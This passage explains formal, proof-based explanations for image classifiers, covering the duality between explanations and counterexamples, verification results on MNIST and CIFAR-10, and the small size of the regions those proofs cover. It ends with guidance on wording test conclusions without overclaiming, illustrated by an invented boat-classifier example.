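Each entry on the left contradicts each entry on the right. Someone who knew only one column could work out the other by finding the smallest sets that contradict every entry in the known column. For example, removing the water contradicts both entries on the left. If the water stays, contradicting both requires removing the hull and the horizon. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) restates a related result for single inputs, and that result has led to efficient ways of listing both kinds of set.

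Ignatiev and colleagues turned the theorem into a procedure that closely resembles Popper's conjectures and refutations. A program proposes an explanation that contradicts all the counterexamples found so far, and a solver tries to prove it. If the proof fails, the solver returns an image for which the explanation fails. The program reduces this image to a new counterexample and continues the search. Unlike Popper's scientist, the program can finish testing an explanation, because the solver can prove that it has no exceptions.

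They demonstrated this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a network that distinguishes 5 from 6. They made each pixel either black or white, chose a patch of 20 pixels in a picture of a 5, and held the other pixels fixed. The program found 20 explanations, each consisting of one black pixel in the patch, and a single counterexample in which all 20 were white. So exactly one of the $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ ways to fill the patch changes the answer to "6". A tester who tried 1,000 random fillings would have had about a 0.1% chance of finding it, and would probably have concluded that the patch didn't matter.

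### How small the proved region is

The guarantee in that experiment applies to one picture of one digit, with a patch of 20 pixels free to change. For a picture of a 6, the patch had seven pixels, which can be filled in 128 ways. The researchers let only these patches change because the full pictures had too many explanations and counterexamples to list.

Newer methods free more pixels but limit how much each can change. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested networks with up to 230,000 nonlinear units, which is large for such work. On MNIST, they let each free pixel change by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For the largest network, the standard kind of explanation kept an average of 452 of a picture's 784 pixels fixed and took about four hours to compute. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures, the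 limit was 16 of the 255 brightness steps, and each picture took over seven hours. Each of these averages covers only three pictures.

The 452 pixels don't necessarily matter, either. The program keeps a pixel fixed when it runs out of time before proving anything, and in these runs it hadn't found a change of answer for any of the 452. De Palma and colleagues therefore propose a version that separates the pixels for which it finds a change of answer from those it leaves undecided. On the same MNIST pictures, it found a change for 207 pixels on average and left 249 undecided, in about 74 minutes.

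With 452 pixels fixed, 332 are free, and each can cover at most half of its range. The proof therefore covers at most

$$0.5^{332}\approx10^{-100}$$

of the possible settings of the free pixels, and only one setting of the others. Most of the excluded pictures would look like static, so this fraction exaggerates the practical loss. But a second photograph of the same boat, taken a moment later, would also fall outside such a region, because the fixed pixels would no longer match exactly. So would the grass edit, which changes most water pixels by far more than 16 steps. The networks had also been through special training to withstand small changes, and their pictures are tiny. A picture for the boat classifier has 49 times as many numbers as one from CIFAR-10.

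A proof can identify which pixels matter, but, as with a heatmap, a person still has to work out which property of those pixels matters. *VeriX* (2022) computed explanations of this kind for traffic signs, and for signs with irregular dark shapes, such as "road work", the essential pixels lay in the white background. Proof is therefore most useful for a narrow question, such as whether slight changes in brightness anywhere in the water could make the classifier miss one particular boat.

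### Wording the conclusion

A tester can avoid claiming too much by filling in a fixed list of details. The right-hand column continues the invented example, where we assume the tester drew the 100 photographs at random from one harbour's archive.

| Detail | Boat example |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Version 3 of the boat classifier |
| Images and selection | 100 daytime photographs of single boats afloat, drawn at random from the archive |
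| Change and control | Water replaced by grass, compared with sky replaced by other sky |
| Result | The boat score fell by 0.31 more on average (95% interval 0.23 to 0.39) |
| Rivals the result counts against | Any background edit of this size has the same effect |
| Rivals still open | The colour or smoothness of the water, damage along the hull, an effect of the grass itself |

The claim could be: "In 100 daytime photographs of single boats afloat, drawn at random from one harbour's archive, replacing the water with grass lowered version 3's boat score by 0.31 more on average than replacing the sky did (95% interval 0.23 to 0.39). The larger drop could be due to losing the water itself, losing its colour and smoothness, or adding the grass."

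The past tense matters when reporting the result, because changing "lowered" to "lowers" extends the claim to photographs that were not tested. If the tested photographs are a random sample from the archive, the tester can use the present tense for the archive's average. Shorter wordings of the result usually add a claim that nobody tested.

| Tempting wording | What the tests support |
|---|---|
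| "It recognises boats by the water." | Replacing the water lowered the score, but the classifier still labelled 55 of the 100 boats "boat" on grass. |
| "It never mistakes a lake for a boat." | It labelled none of 60 lakes "boat", so the rate could be up to 4.9% among photographs collected in the same way. |
| "Unit 12 detects water." | In this collection, the pictures that most excited unit 12 showed water. |
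| "We have proved which pixels matter." | For this picture, with these pixels fixed, no change of up to 0.25 in the others alters the answer. |

People usually run such tests to learn about other images, so a report that covers only the tested images won't satisfy a harbour authority. The tester can add a prediction about other images in a separate sentence, along with the assumption it depends on and an image that would test it: "We expect a similar drop in other harbours, assuming that the classifier responds to rough or brown water as it does to calm blue-grey water. We would first check this with photographs of boats on a muddy river."
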